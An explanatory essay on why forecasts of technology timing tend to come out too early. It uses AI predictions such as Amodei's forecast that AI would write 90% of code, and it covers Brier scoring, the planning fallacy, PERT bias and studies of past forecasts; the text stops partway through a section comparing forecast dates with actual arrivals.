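# Why forecasts of technology timing tend to be early, and how one-year deadlines distort the grading of AI predictions

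## What a dated prediction claims and how it is graded

A dated prediction states that a particular event will happen by or during a particular time. Company executives make such predictions about their products, and analysts publish annual lists of them. On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, thousands of members assign probabilities to public questions about elections, wars and inventions. The dates matter because a government that expects a technology in two years prepares differently from one that expects it in fifteen. Forecasters often get the date wrong even when they name the right development. People still disagree about whether these errors run mostly in one direction and how much they should count against the forecaster.

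### What, how much and by when

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a public interview to the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said he expected that within three to six months the world would reach the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

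The 90% forecast contains three claims: AI systems will take over the writing of software, they will write 90% of the code (forecasters call this figure the threshold), and they will reach that share by a deadline, which is 10 September 2025 on the most generous reading. Some of these claims can prove true while others fail. AI might take over much of the work but stall at half, or it might pass 90% two years after the deadline.

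Amodei did not say whose code he meant or what counts as code. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, charitably took him to mean Anthropic's own code and estimated the share written by AI in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, posted about seven months after the interview. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, later published its own figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covers those from June 2026, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* covers those in the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

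| Period | What counts as code at Anthropic | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Lines merged into shared code | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Any useful code, including scripts that run once | probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Code entering the production codebase | over 80% | The Decoder |
| Second quarter of 2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | over 90% | The Decoder |
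| September 2026 | "Contributions" to the codebase | over 90% | Business Standard |

On the broadest count, AI may have been writing close to 90% of Anthropic's code by the autumn of 2025. On the narrower count of production code, the share probably passed 90% between June and September 2026, if a "contribution" in the filing is roughly the same as production code in the June figures. That assumption is uncertain because, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic did not specify whether a contribution is a line, a change or a set of changes. If Amodei meant everybody's code, the answer changes again. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists 75% at Google and 20 to 30% for some of the code at Microsoft, but warns that companies' figures are not always comparable.

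An event's arrival time is the moment it happens under a stated definition. Without that definition, the forecast can only be compared with a range of possible arrival times, which in this case are almost a year apart.

### Too early and too late

A forecast's error is the arrival time minus the forecast date, so it is positive when the forecast was too early and negative when it was too late. By the narrower count above, Amodei's outer date of 10 September 2025 was roughly nine to twelve months too early.

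From here on, "too early" and "too late" describe the forecast, not the event. In everyday speech, people often apply "early" to the event instead. They say a breakthrough "came early" when it happened before they expected, which means their forecast was too late. The economist Lehmann (2025) also applies the word to the event in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. But investors who say "we were early" about a bet that paid off years later are talking about their forecast.

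A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it names, which was three to six months in Amodei's case. The resolution window is the period in which the event must happen for the prediction to count as right, and the deadline is the end of that window. A late arrival is a predicted event that happens after the deadline, which means the forecast date was too early.

### A date, a probability or a whole distribution

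The simplest forecast is a single date. In October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called it "plausible" that his company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

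A grader can mark a single predicted date right or wrong and, once the event has happened, measure the error in months. But the grader can't tell from the date how sure the forecaster was. A word like "plausible" doesn't help much, because it fits a 30% chance about as well as an 80% one. The exact wording also affects the grade. An event in November 2026 satisfies a forecast of "by the end of 2027" but not "in 2027", which rules out earlier dates.

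Giving a probability for an event by a deadline makes the forecaster's confidence explicit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. No single outcome can show such a forecast to be wrong, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. A grader needs many similar forecasts, each with an exact number, so "60% or more" has to become 60%, or 70%, before anyone can score it. The forecast also doesn't specify how the remaining probability is distributed, so someone who expects the event in 2029 if it misses the deadline could give the same number as someone who thinks it would then never happen.

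A forecaster can instead give a full distribution, which spreads the probability over all the possible dates. Metaculus asks for one on questions such as "When will humans land on Mars?", where members shape a curve that is higher over the dates they find more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 25% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The forecast then implies a 40% chance that the event happens by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2029. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2029. Once the event happens, a grader can score the forecast by how much probability it placed near the true date.

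Forecasters seldom give this much detail, so graders have to guess at it. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months and a probability of around 65% by month six. That is a fair reading, but a grader who thought Amodei was nearly certain of the range would put the probability by month six above 90% and judge him more harshly for the same words.

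### Hits, partials and misses

Many public scorecards use three grades. A prediction is a hit if the event happened as described within the resolution window, a miss if it did not, and a partial, usually worth half a hit, if the result was somewhere in between. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, awards partials when a forecast got the direction right but failed on a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted, a different company drove the trend, or a figure fell just short of the threshold. Its list of such cases does not include events that happened as predicted but after the deadline.

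Grades for Amodei's forecast varied with the grader. After six months, the news site The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Amodei told an interviewer in the autumn of 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research disagreed, judging the forecast probably false in any straightforward sense. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast a year after it was made and was much milder, saying that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then and that Amodei's fault was mainly that the remark was facile. With six extra months of progress to consider, the blog's author was in effect grading the event and the size, but not the date.

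### Calibration and the Brier score

Flat statements can be graded as hits or misses, but probabilities are usually graded by calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency of events. About 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), sorting them into five bands by stated probability. It rained on no more than half of the occasions in any band, even the band of 80% and above. Higher probabilities did tend to go with more rain, so the forecaster knew something, but the probabilities needed scaling down.

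Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If twenty independent events each have a 60% chance, twelve will happen on average, but luck commonly moves the count by about two either way. Ten predictions a year are therefore very little evidence of whether the people making them are calibrated. Calibration is also not enough by itself. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

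The Brier score takes in both qualities. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the version now common for yes/no events: take the difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

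Take the 65% that Redwood Research read into Amodei's forecast, and suppose that AI had not reached 90% of merged code by the six-month mark. The score is

$$(0.65 - 0)^2 = 0.4225.$$

If the event had happened in time, the score would have been $(0.65 - 1)^2 = 0.1225$. A sceptic who had said 20% would have scored 0.04 on the actual outcome, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score of 0.42 would be the same if AI had crossed the threshold a week after the deadline, a year after it, or never.

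Brier wanted a score that would not encourage forecasters to engage in "playing the system", that is, stating something other than what they thought. His score has this property, which makes it a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes there is a 65% chance and says so can expect a score of $0.65 \times 0.1225 + 0.35 \times 0.4225$, or about 0.23. Saying 95% to look bold worsens the expected score to about 0.32. Understating the chance also worsens it, so forecasters can expect the best score when they state what they believe.

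### Events with and without a date

Some events, such as an election, next Tuesday's weather or a film's opening weekend, have a date known in advance. Lehmann calls these events scheduled, and a forecaster only has to predict their outcome. Earthquakes, epidemics, deaths and technical milestones are unscheduled, because they can happen at any time or not at all.

When an event has no scheduled date, the question writer has to choose a deadline, and a yes can be known earlier than a no. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which could resolve yes on any day before 2030 but can resolve no only when 2030 begins. Scheduled events don't have this asymmetry. A forecast of who will win an election next November, for example, can hardly come true after its deadline.

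Most predictions about AI concern events with no scheduled date. Of the 45 yes/no questions that *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers, 41 asked whether some development would occur by a given date. Each deadline was a choice, and a later one could have turned a no into a yes.

### Two disputes

People disagree about whether forecasters' dates tend to be too early. A long-standing view is that technologies usually take longer than forecasters expect. Others think AI is an exception and that forecasts of its progress have mostly been too late. A third view is that the direction of the error depends on the subject, and that predictions about laws and regulation go wrong for reasons that have little to do with technology. Lehmann warns that a record can seem biased in one direction merely because someone checked it before all its deadlines had passed.

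The other dispute is whether a prediction that comes true late should count as wrong. The State of AI Report treats the date as part of the claim, so it counts a late prediction as wrong. Critics of one-year windows object that this gives the same grade to a forecaster who was a few months off and one who predicted something that never happened. A middle position is to count the late prediction as a miss but score the timing error separately.

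## The view that forecasters name dates that are too early

Technology forecasts have a reputation for promising too much too soon. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay on the University of Minnesota's website, accepts this as a general impression but not as a universal rule. People do not commute by helicopter or live in underwater cities, but railways, cars, computers and mobile phones all spread further than most people expected. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on many old technology predictions, concludes that futurists judged fairly well what would become feasible, but were often too optimistic about when and showed little ability to pick which working prototypes would sell.

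These are impressions, and people remember failed forecasts, such as flying cars, better than forecasts that came true on time. A better argument for the view is that a knowledgeable person can arrive at a date that is too early in several well-understood ways, some of which don't require a mistaken belief.

### The planning fallacy

People often expect to finish their own work sooner than they do. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take even after many earlier ones have run late. Wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation, because people often keep making the error even when it harms them.

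Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people rely on evidence about the particular case, even when it is thin, and neglect the record of similar cases. Someone predicting when a building will be finished, for example, might study the drawings, the crew and the order of the work, but not look up how long similar buildings took. Their remedy, now usually called the outside view, is to ask how long such projects usually last, without trying to imagine how this one might go wrong. They considered adding time for delays a poor substitute because planners tend to stay too close to their original figure.

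Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student gave a best guess of the submission date, plus a date for if everything went as well as it possibly could and another for if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator's records showed that the theses took 55.5 days on average.

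| What the student assumed | Average prediction | Students who finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

Slightly more than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real overrun was longer. Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77), so the guesses roughly predicted the order in which students would finish, even though the dates were wrong.

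Buehler and his colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. Plans for the work made up 71% of the thoughts, past experience 7% and possible obstacles 3%. In another experiment, students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer exercise that was due in one or two weeks. Those who received no special instructions expected to need 5.5 days and took 6.8, and 29% finished by the date they had predicted. Recalling earlier assignments before predicting helped little. But some students also had to describe how they might finish this exercise as close to its deadline as they usually finished assignments. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished by their predicted date.

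That result supports the outside view, although the predictions were no more accurate. Errors in the last group no longer ran mostly in one direction, but their typical size was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days among students without instructions.

Schedules for large projects also tend to set dates that are too early. *Delusions of Success* (Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, 2022) cites findings by the US Government Accountability Office that major defence programmes deliver their capabilities more than two years late. It proposes correcting new schedules with the histories of 116 earlier programmes, a method known as reference class forecasting. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* sets out the steps: collecting similar projects, working out the spread of their results, and comparing the new project with that spread.

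How far the planning fallacy applies to technology forecasts depends first on who is forecasting. In their last experiment, Buehler and his colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish, and the observers' dates were too late. The fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust a company's date for its own product, but not a reason to expect early dates from outside analysts or Metaculus members. Altman's date for an AI research intern was the kind of forecast most exposed to the fallacy, and by OpenAI's own measurements the company met it.

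The size of the effect is also in doubt. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, reviewed the research on how people estimate how long work will take and found no general tendency in either direction. Estimates for small tasks were unbiased or even too long. Software projects of at least 100 working hours did overrun, by a median of about 20%, while the students' theses overran by 64%. If technology took 20% longer than forecast, a five-year forecast would be one year too early, which is too little to explain forecasts that miss by decades.

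The underlying cause may be faulty memory. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that people underestimate how long a task will take partly because they remember it as shorter than it was. They did not underestimate tasks that were new to them. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) tested tasks of one to fifteen minutes and found that people overestimated the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, found that people predicted more accurately when given measured durations, either their own or other people's.

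The finding about new tasks counts against the planning fallacy as an explanation for early dates in technology, since nobody has built the first machine of its kind before. But a finding from laboratory tasks that took a quarter of an hour may not apply to a decade of engineering, and building a new machine usually involves a good deal of familiar work. The outside view is also hard to apply to something new. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a prediction with little or no record of similar cases. A forecaster can choose a broader class, such as all medical research programmes, but different classes give different dates.

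A direct test would compare forecasts of the same event by people building the technology and by informed outsiders. If the planning fallacy explains the early dates, the builders' dates should be earlier and less accurate than the outsiders', and the gap should shrink after the builders study how long comparable projects took.

### When every part has to be ready

Suppose that a driverless taxi service needs five things before it can open in a city: dependable software, affordable sensors, a carmaker willing to supply vehicles, a depot and an insurer. Each has an 80% chance of being in place by the end of 2028, and the five are independent. The chance that all of them are in place by then is

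$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

A forecaster who finds every item on the list likely to be ready might well announce the service for 2028, although the odds are two to one against. Each item would need a probability of about 87% for the opening to have an even chance. With ten items at 80% each, the chance falls to 11%.

Kahneman and Tversky made the same point about buildings, which open on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at adding up small risks intuitively.

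Mathematicians had already found a version of this error in PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a formal planning method the US Navy developed in the late 1950s to schedule the Polaris missile programme. A PERT planner draws the project as a network of tasks, with arrows showing which tasks must wait for others. If every duration were known exactly, the project would take as long as the longest path through the network. Durations in research are uncertain, so the planner replaces each one with its average, finds the longest path and treats its length as the expected duration of the project.

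That last step gives a figure that is too low. Take two tasks that run side by side, each of which is equally likely to take one year or three. The average for each is two years, so PERT gives two years for the project. But the project takes one year only if both tasks are quick, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it takes three. The true average is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 3 = 2.5 \text{ years}.$$

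With five such tasks running in parallel, the figure is 2.9 years. The project can't finish until its slowest task does, so finishing one task early doesn't help if another is late.

Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, published a method that is usually much closer to the true average and never further from it than the PERT figure. A year later Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, stated that PERT's estimate of the expected duration is always optimistic. (For a single chain of tasks it is exactly right, since averages then simply add up.) He also showed how the error grows. If two independent tasks have normally distributed durations with the same average $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the expected time until both are done is

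$$\mu + \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

If each standard deviation is one year, the second term is 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. The error grows without limit as the timing of the tasks becomes less certain.

Unlike the planning fallacy, this source of early dates doesn't depend on misjudging any single task. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, analysed errors in the estimates for single tasks separately from errors in combining them. A planner could estimate the average duration of every task perfectly and still get a date that is too early for the project. The error is largest when several paths are about equally long and all very uncertain. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes an actual project like this, where a manager using PERT would have thought the chances of finishing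 on time were very good when they were very poor.

Van Slyke thought many real networks probably have one path so much longer than the rest that the error is tolerable. A technology with one hard problem and four easy ones is such a case, because its date depends almost entirely on the hard problem.

The 33% figure also assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. Parts of a technology often share a budget, a team or a supplier, so they tend to be on time or late together. If the five parts of the taxi service always succeeded or failed together, the chance of opening by 2028 would be 80%. With partial dependence of this kind, the chance is between 33% and 80%, and a more precise estimate requires knowing what the parts have in common.

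Engineers can also drop a part that isn't ready or find a way round it. The economist Albert Hirschman thought people underestimate both the problems ahead and their own ability to solve them, so the two errors would offset each other. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, cited by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, found this pattern in only 22% of the large infrastructure projects they studied. For technologies, a bigger exception is a goal with several independent routes to it, because extra routes make an early arrival more likely.

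One could test whether forecasters make this mistake by asking them for the probability that each part will be ready by a given date and, separately, the probability that the whole technology will be. Forecasters who combine the parts correctly will give a clearly lower probability for the whole, unless they can explain why the parts would succeed together. Overdue technologies also provide evidence. If most of the parts were ready on the forecast date and only one or two delayed the product, the forecaster probably didn't account for needing every part at once, but if all the parts were late, the estimates for the parts were themselves too early.

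### Naming the most likely date

A forecaster who names the most likely arrival date will usually be too early, even with an accurate picture of the possibilities. An invention can't arrive before today, but there is no limit to how late it can be, so the distribution of arrival times has a long right tail. In a distribution of this shape, the most likely date comes well before the median.

A common model for such times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows the familiar bell curve. It has two parameters: the median $m$, and $\sigma$, which measures the uncertainty. Take a median of 5 years and a $\sigma$ of 0.8, which means there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the event arrives between 2.2 and 11.1 years from now. The most likely time, called the mode, is

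$$m\,e^{-\sigma^2} = 5\,e^{-0.64} \approx 2.6 \text{ years},$$

and the mean is

$$m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} = 5\,e^{0.32} \approx 6.9 \text{ years}.$$

| Date named | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.6 | 21% |
| Median | 5.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.9 | 66% |

"In two and a half years" is the correct answer to the question "When will it most likely happen?" Yet that date will be too early about four times in five, and on average by more than four years. The gap depends on the uncertainty. With $\sigma$ at 0.4, the most likely date is 4.3 years away, and the chance of arrival by then rises to 34%.

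Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate the point with 1,000 drives to work. The most common time, or mode, was about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the drives took 30 minutes or less. A driver who wanted to be 90% sure of arriving on time had to allow 55 minutes. People may name the mode because it gives them the best chance of being almost exactly right. In this example, 36% of the drives came within five minutes of the mode, compared with 30% for the median. When the mode is wrong, though, it is usually because the drive takes longer.

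Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software developers estimated how long a programming task would take and then explained what their estimate meant. For 37% of them, it was the time needed if nothing unexpected happened, and for 27% it was the most likely time (the mode). Another 5% had given a time they thought they were as likely to exceed as not, 9% had given a cautious figure, and 22% didn't know what their estimate meant. Assuming the usual lopsided distribution of completion times, nearly two thirds of the developers had given figures that they should have expected to exceed more often than not.

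One can check whether forecasters gave the mode by asking how likely they think the event is by the date they named. An answer of 20 or 30% would suggest that they did. In the study of everyday tasks by Buehler and his colleagues, students were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the date they named, but only 37% of the projects were finished by then. The students believed in their dates, so deliberately choosing the mode can't explain their error. Public forecasts of technology often come without a probability, so either explanation is possible.

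The lognormal curve is an assumption, and it fits some events poorly. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. The most likely year is then always the next one. A forecaster who named it would be wrong nine times in ten, and few serious forecasters say "next year" every year. People probably name the most likely date mainly for projects with visible stages, where that date is natural to picture.

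The long tail also makes bias harder to measure. A forecaster who always gave the correct median would be too early half the time. But in the example above, the average error would be 1.9 years on the early side, because the longest delays are much larger than the largest errors in the other direction. An average error like this is not evidence that the forecaster's beliefs were wrong.

### Demonstration and wide use

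A technology may take decades to go from its first working example to ordinary use. A forecaster who has seen a prototype, or expects one soon, may predict that ordinary use will come soon after the prototype.

Electricity is a favourite example. Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that engineers had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and motors by 1885, but electricity began to transform factories only in the early twentieth century. Steam took a similar course. Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802, and by 1814, when George Stephenson began building his own, most people had written off the idea as impractical.

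Ridley tells these stories to illustrate Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, a longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. Nobody seems to know when he first said it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the year as 1978. The forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told Ridley that it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. The idea was circulating by 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

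Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) argues that excited people overestimate a technology's early effects because they lose sight of mundane obstacles, and underestimate its long-term effects because they overlook how its consequences compound.

The usual pattern of adoption explains part of the delay. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that the share of people using a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the share takes ten years to climb from 10% to 90% on such a curve, it takes about five and a half years to go from 1% to 10% and another five to reach 50%. A forecaster who correctly predicts when use will reach 1%, but treats that as the technology's arrival, will be more than ten years too early for use by half the population.

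Old technologies can stay in use even longer. According to the same essay, both supporters and opponents of the railway expected it to replace the horse. But passengers and goods had to get to the station, so the railways created more work for horses. The number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905.

If forecasters confuse demonstration with adoption, their dates should match a technology's first demonstration much better than its wide use. Checking this requires recording both dates for every technology and comparing the same forecasts with each. This also prevents a common unfairness, in which a critic calls a forecast too early because hardly anyone owns the technology, when the forecaster predicted only that it would be possible.

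Amara's law supports the view less than its popularity suggests. It is about the size of a technology's effects, and a forecast can overstate those while getting the date right. If people also expect too little in the long run, as the law's second half holds, their long-range forecasts would be too late. The law also sets no boundary between the short run and the long run, so almost any record fits it. Ridley suggests that expectations are too high for the first ten years, about right at fifteen and too low at twenty, but this is his own rough estimate.

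The examples also come from technologies that succeeded. A commenter under *Futurism's Track Record* offers airships as a counterexample. After the first one flew in the mid-nineteenth century, writers predicted that airships would capture cities and sink navies. In 1880, a disappointed believer could have used Amara's law to justify waiting longer. The law describes the delay before a technology succeeds, but a forecaster can't use it during the delay to tell whether a technology will eventually succeed, like electricity, or disappoint, like airships.

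### Selection and incentives

Forecasters could be unbiased as a group even if the forecasts that reach the public are too early. If a technology will arrive in ten years and ten experts guess at random between five and fifteen years, their average will be about right. But if a newspaper reports only the earliest guess because it is the most exciting, the published forecast will be about 5.9 years on average. The more experts there are and the more they disagree, the earlier the reported date will be.

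Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain it with ten house painters who each estimate how long a job will take. If the customer hires the painter with the lowest price, the work will tend to overrun, even though the painters' estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Investors face the same problem when they back the research team that names the earliest date. Career choice could have a similar effect, since someone who thinks fusion power is fifteen years away has more reason to become a fusion researcher than someone who thinks it is sixty years away.

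Some evidence suggests that overconfident bids come from people who know less. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study of 35 software companies in which those that had learned more about the project in a preliminary phase asked for about 70% more than the others. In another case, however, seven companies bid for a job and then each carried it out. The lowest bidder, which had estimated only 18% of the median time, was the most competent and finished on schedule with good quality. An unusually early date alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster understands the work very well or very poorly.

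Incentives affect what people say they expect. A founder who promises a product in two years can raise money more easily than one who promises it in ten, and some people deliberately distort their estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a survey of information technology professionals in which 66% reported having lied in connection with predictions of cost or time. They also cite data from 31 large road projects in Norway. On average, final costs matched the budgets set at the start of construction almost exactly, but they were 53% above the earlier estimates that parliament had used to decide whether to build. Those figures concern money, but a planner who needs approval has the same reason to understate the time.

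Rewards can also shift what people sincerely expect. In another experiment in their book, people who could earn money by being among the fastest at folding paper figures predicted shorter times than a group without that reward, but both groups took about the same time.

Most early dates may still be honest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen consider the claim that deception is the main cause of optimistic predictions poorly documented, at least for predictions of time. Incentives can also favour later dates. Waiters overstate how long customers will wait for a table because they would rather surprise customers pleasantly than anger them. When experimenters paid people to predict their own working time accurately, they overestimated it. A company has good reason to be cautious if it must pay a penalty for late delivery, but not if it is still looking for investors.

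A date from a company can also be a target. OpenAI's date for a research intern was a goal for its staff as well as a forecast for the public. Targets affect how productively people work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe research in which software teams were more productive when a client had bargained their time estimates down by up to 20%, and less productive when the cut was larger. A manager may therefore name a date that the team has only a 30% chance of meeting, because naming it helps the team finish sooner. If the product is late, the date was too early as a forecast, but setting it may still have sped up the work.

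Comparing what people say in public with what they say when they have nothing to sell would help separate these causes. If incentives are at work, executives should name later dates in an anonymous survey, or when betting their own money, than they do in public. If selection is at work, dates from the people whom journalists quote and investors fund should be earlier than dates from a random sample of equally qualified people. Famous predictions are a poor guide to how forecasters in general perform, because an early date may be what made them famous.

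## What past technology forecasts show about the direction of error

Several researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true, but most didn't measure whether the forecast dates tended to be too early or too late. A prediction that a machine will exist by 2000 counts as a hit if the machine appears in 1975, even though the date was 25 years too late, and as a miss if it appears in 2010. Such predictions can fail only by being too early, so a low success rate doesn't prove that forecasters tend to be early. To measure that tendency, a researcher has to compare each forecast date with the date the event happened.

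*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel judged 100 predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) similarly assesses military forecasts from the 1990s. It also reports the errors of TechCast, William Halal's project, which relies on volunteer experts, according to the National Academies. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecast dates with actual ones. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how the forecasts turned out in past rounds of a national survey about future technology, which experts in Japan have answered about every five years since 1971.

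| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result | Measured direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A good average rating from eight judges | about 45% | No |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | average score of 0.76 out of 1 | No |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts of many technologies | Event within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Yes |
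| TechCast, as reported by Kott and Perconti | Year in which a technology reaches 30% adoption in industrialised countries | No pass mark, only the size of the error | +3/−1 years at a ten-year horizon | Yes |
| Yokoo | Topics from five Japanese surveys, 1971 to 1992 | Fully or partly realised by 2009 | about 70% | Only in part |

### Predictions with a fixed deadline

Kahn and Wiener were right about nearly half of the 100 innovations on their main list, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that they expected 90 or more to arrive by 2000. Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations and gave them even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given the innovations on the main list chances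 above 83%.

If he is right, the result does bear on direction, because Kahn and Wiener put far too much probability on the years before 2000. For a rough idea of the size, suppose that an innovation which has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving in every year. If $p$ is the chance that it arrives within the 33 years from 1967 to 2000, the median arrival time is

$$33 \times \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \text{ years}.$$

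The median is about 10 years with $p$ at 0.9 and about 38 years with $p$ at 0.45, so on this assumption Kahn and Wiener's typical date was some 28 years too early. This overstates the error for the innovations that did arrive, because the list also included some that may never arrive, such as human hibernation for months or years. Albright's judges graded innovations that might still happen separately, but the success rate does not distinguish these from plain errors.

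Vague wording makes the 45% uncertain. Muehlhauser notes that the judges largely agreed about clear predictions, such as satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and disagreed about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Who does the judging may matter too. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself, with only 3% plainly wrong. Both were grading their own work, unlike Albright's panel. Lenience can't explain the whole gap, though, because these are different forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's.

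Kott and Perconti's much higher score comes partly from an easier standard. They counted a technology as available if a finished system had passed its tests, was for sale, or was in trial use in any technologically developed country, even if no army had adopted it. Their ten judges, all senior scientists working for the US Army, could also give partial credit. Their reason for the standard is sensible, since armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon, and a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict wars. But the standard doesn't penalize forecasters for confusing a working system with widespread use, which is one reason forecast dates come out too early.

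The score also doesn't show whether the wrong forecasts were too early or too late. The list includes one source's prediction that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, and two others' prediction of combat aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft. These can't both be true. If the first was wrong, the forecaster was too late, and if the second was wrong, the forecasters were too early. Kott and Perconti also dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible by 2020, if research goes well" became "available by 2020", which makes some forecasts look more confident than they were.

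Kott and Perconti published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so the judges may have marked down technologies that were about to arrive. On the other hand, one of the five sources was a novel, *The War in 2020*, which they call uncannily accurate on some technologies. Famous successes are easier to find decades later than forgotten failures. Kott and Perconti searched systematically for works that named 2020, which reduces this bias but can't remove it. They think a more serious gap is that they left out technologies that arrived without any of their sources predicting them. Any study that starts from old predictions will miss these cases, in which people expected too little.

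### Dates compared with actual arrivals

As Kott and Perconti describe it, the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used allows a larger error for a longer forecast. An event forecast for two years away must happen within about seven months of the forecast date. The allowance is three years for a ten-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year forecast. Long-range forecasts did worse even with this larger allowance.

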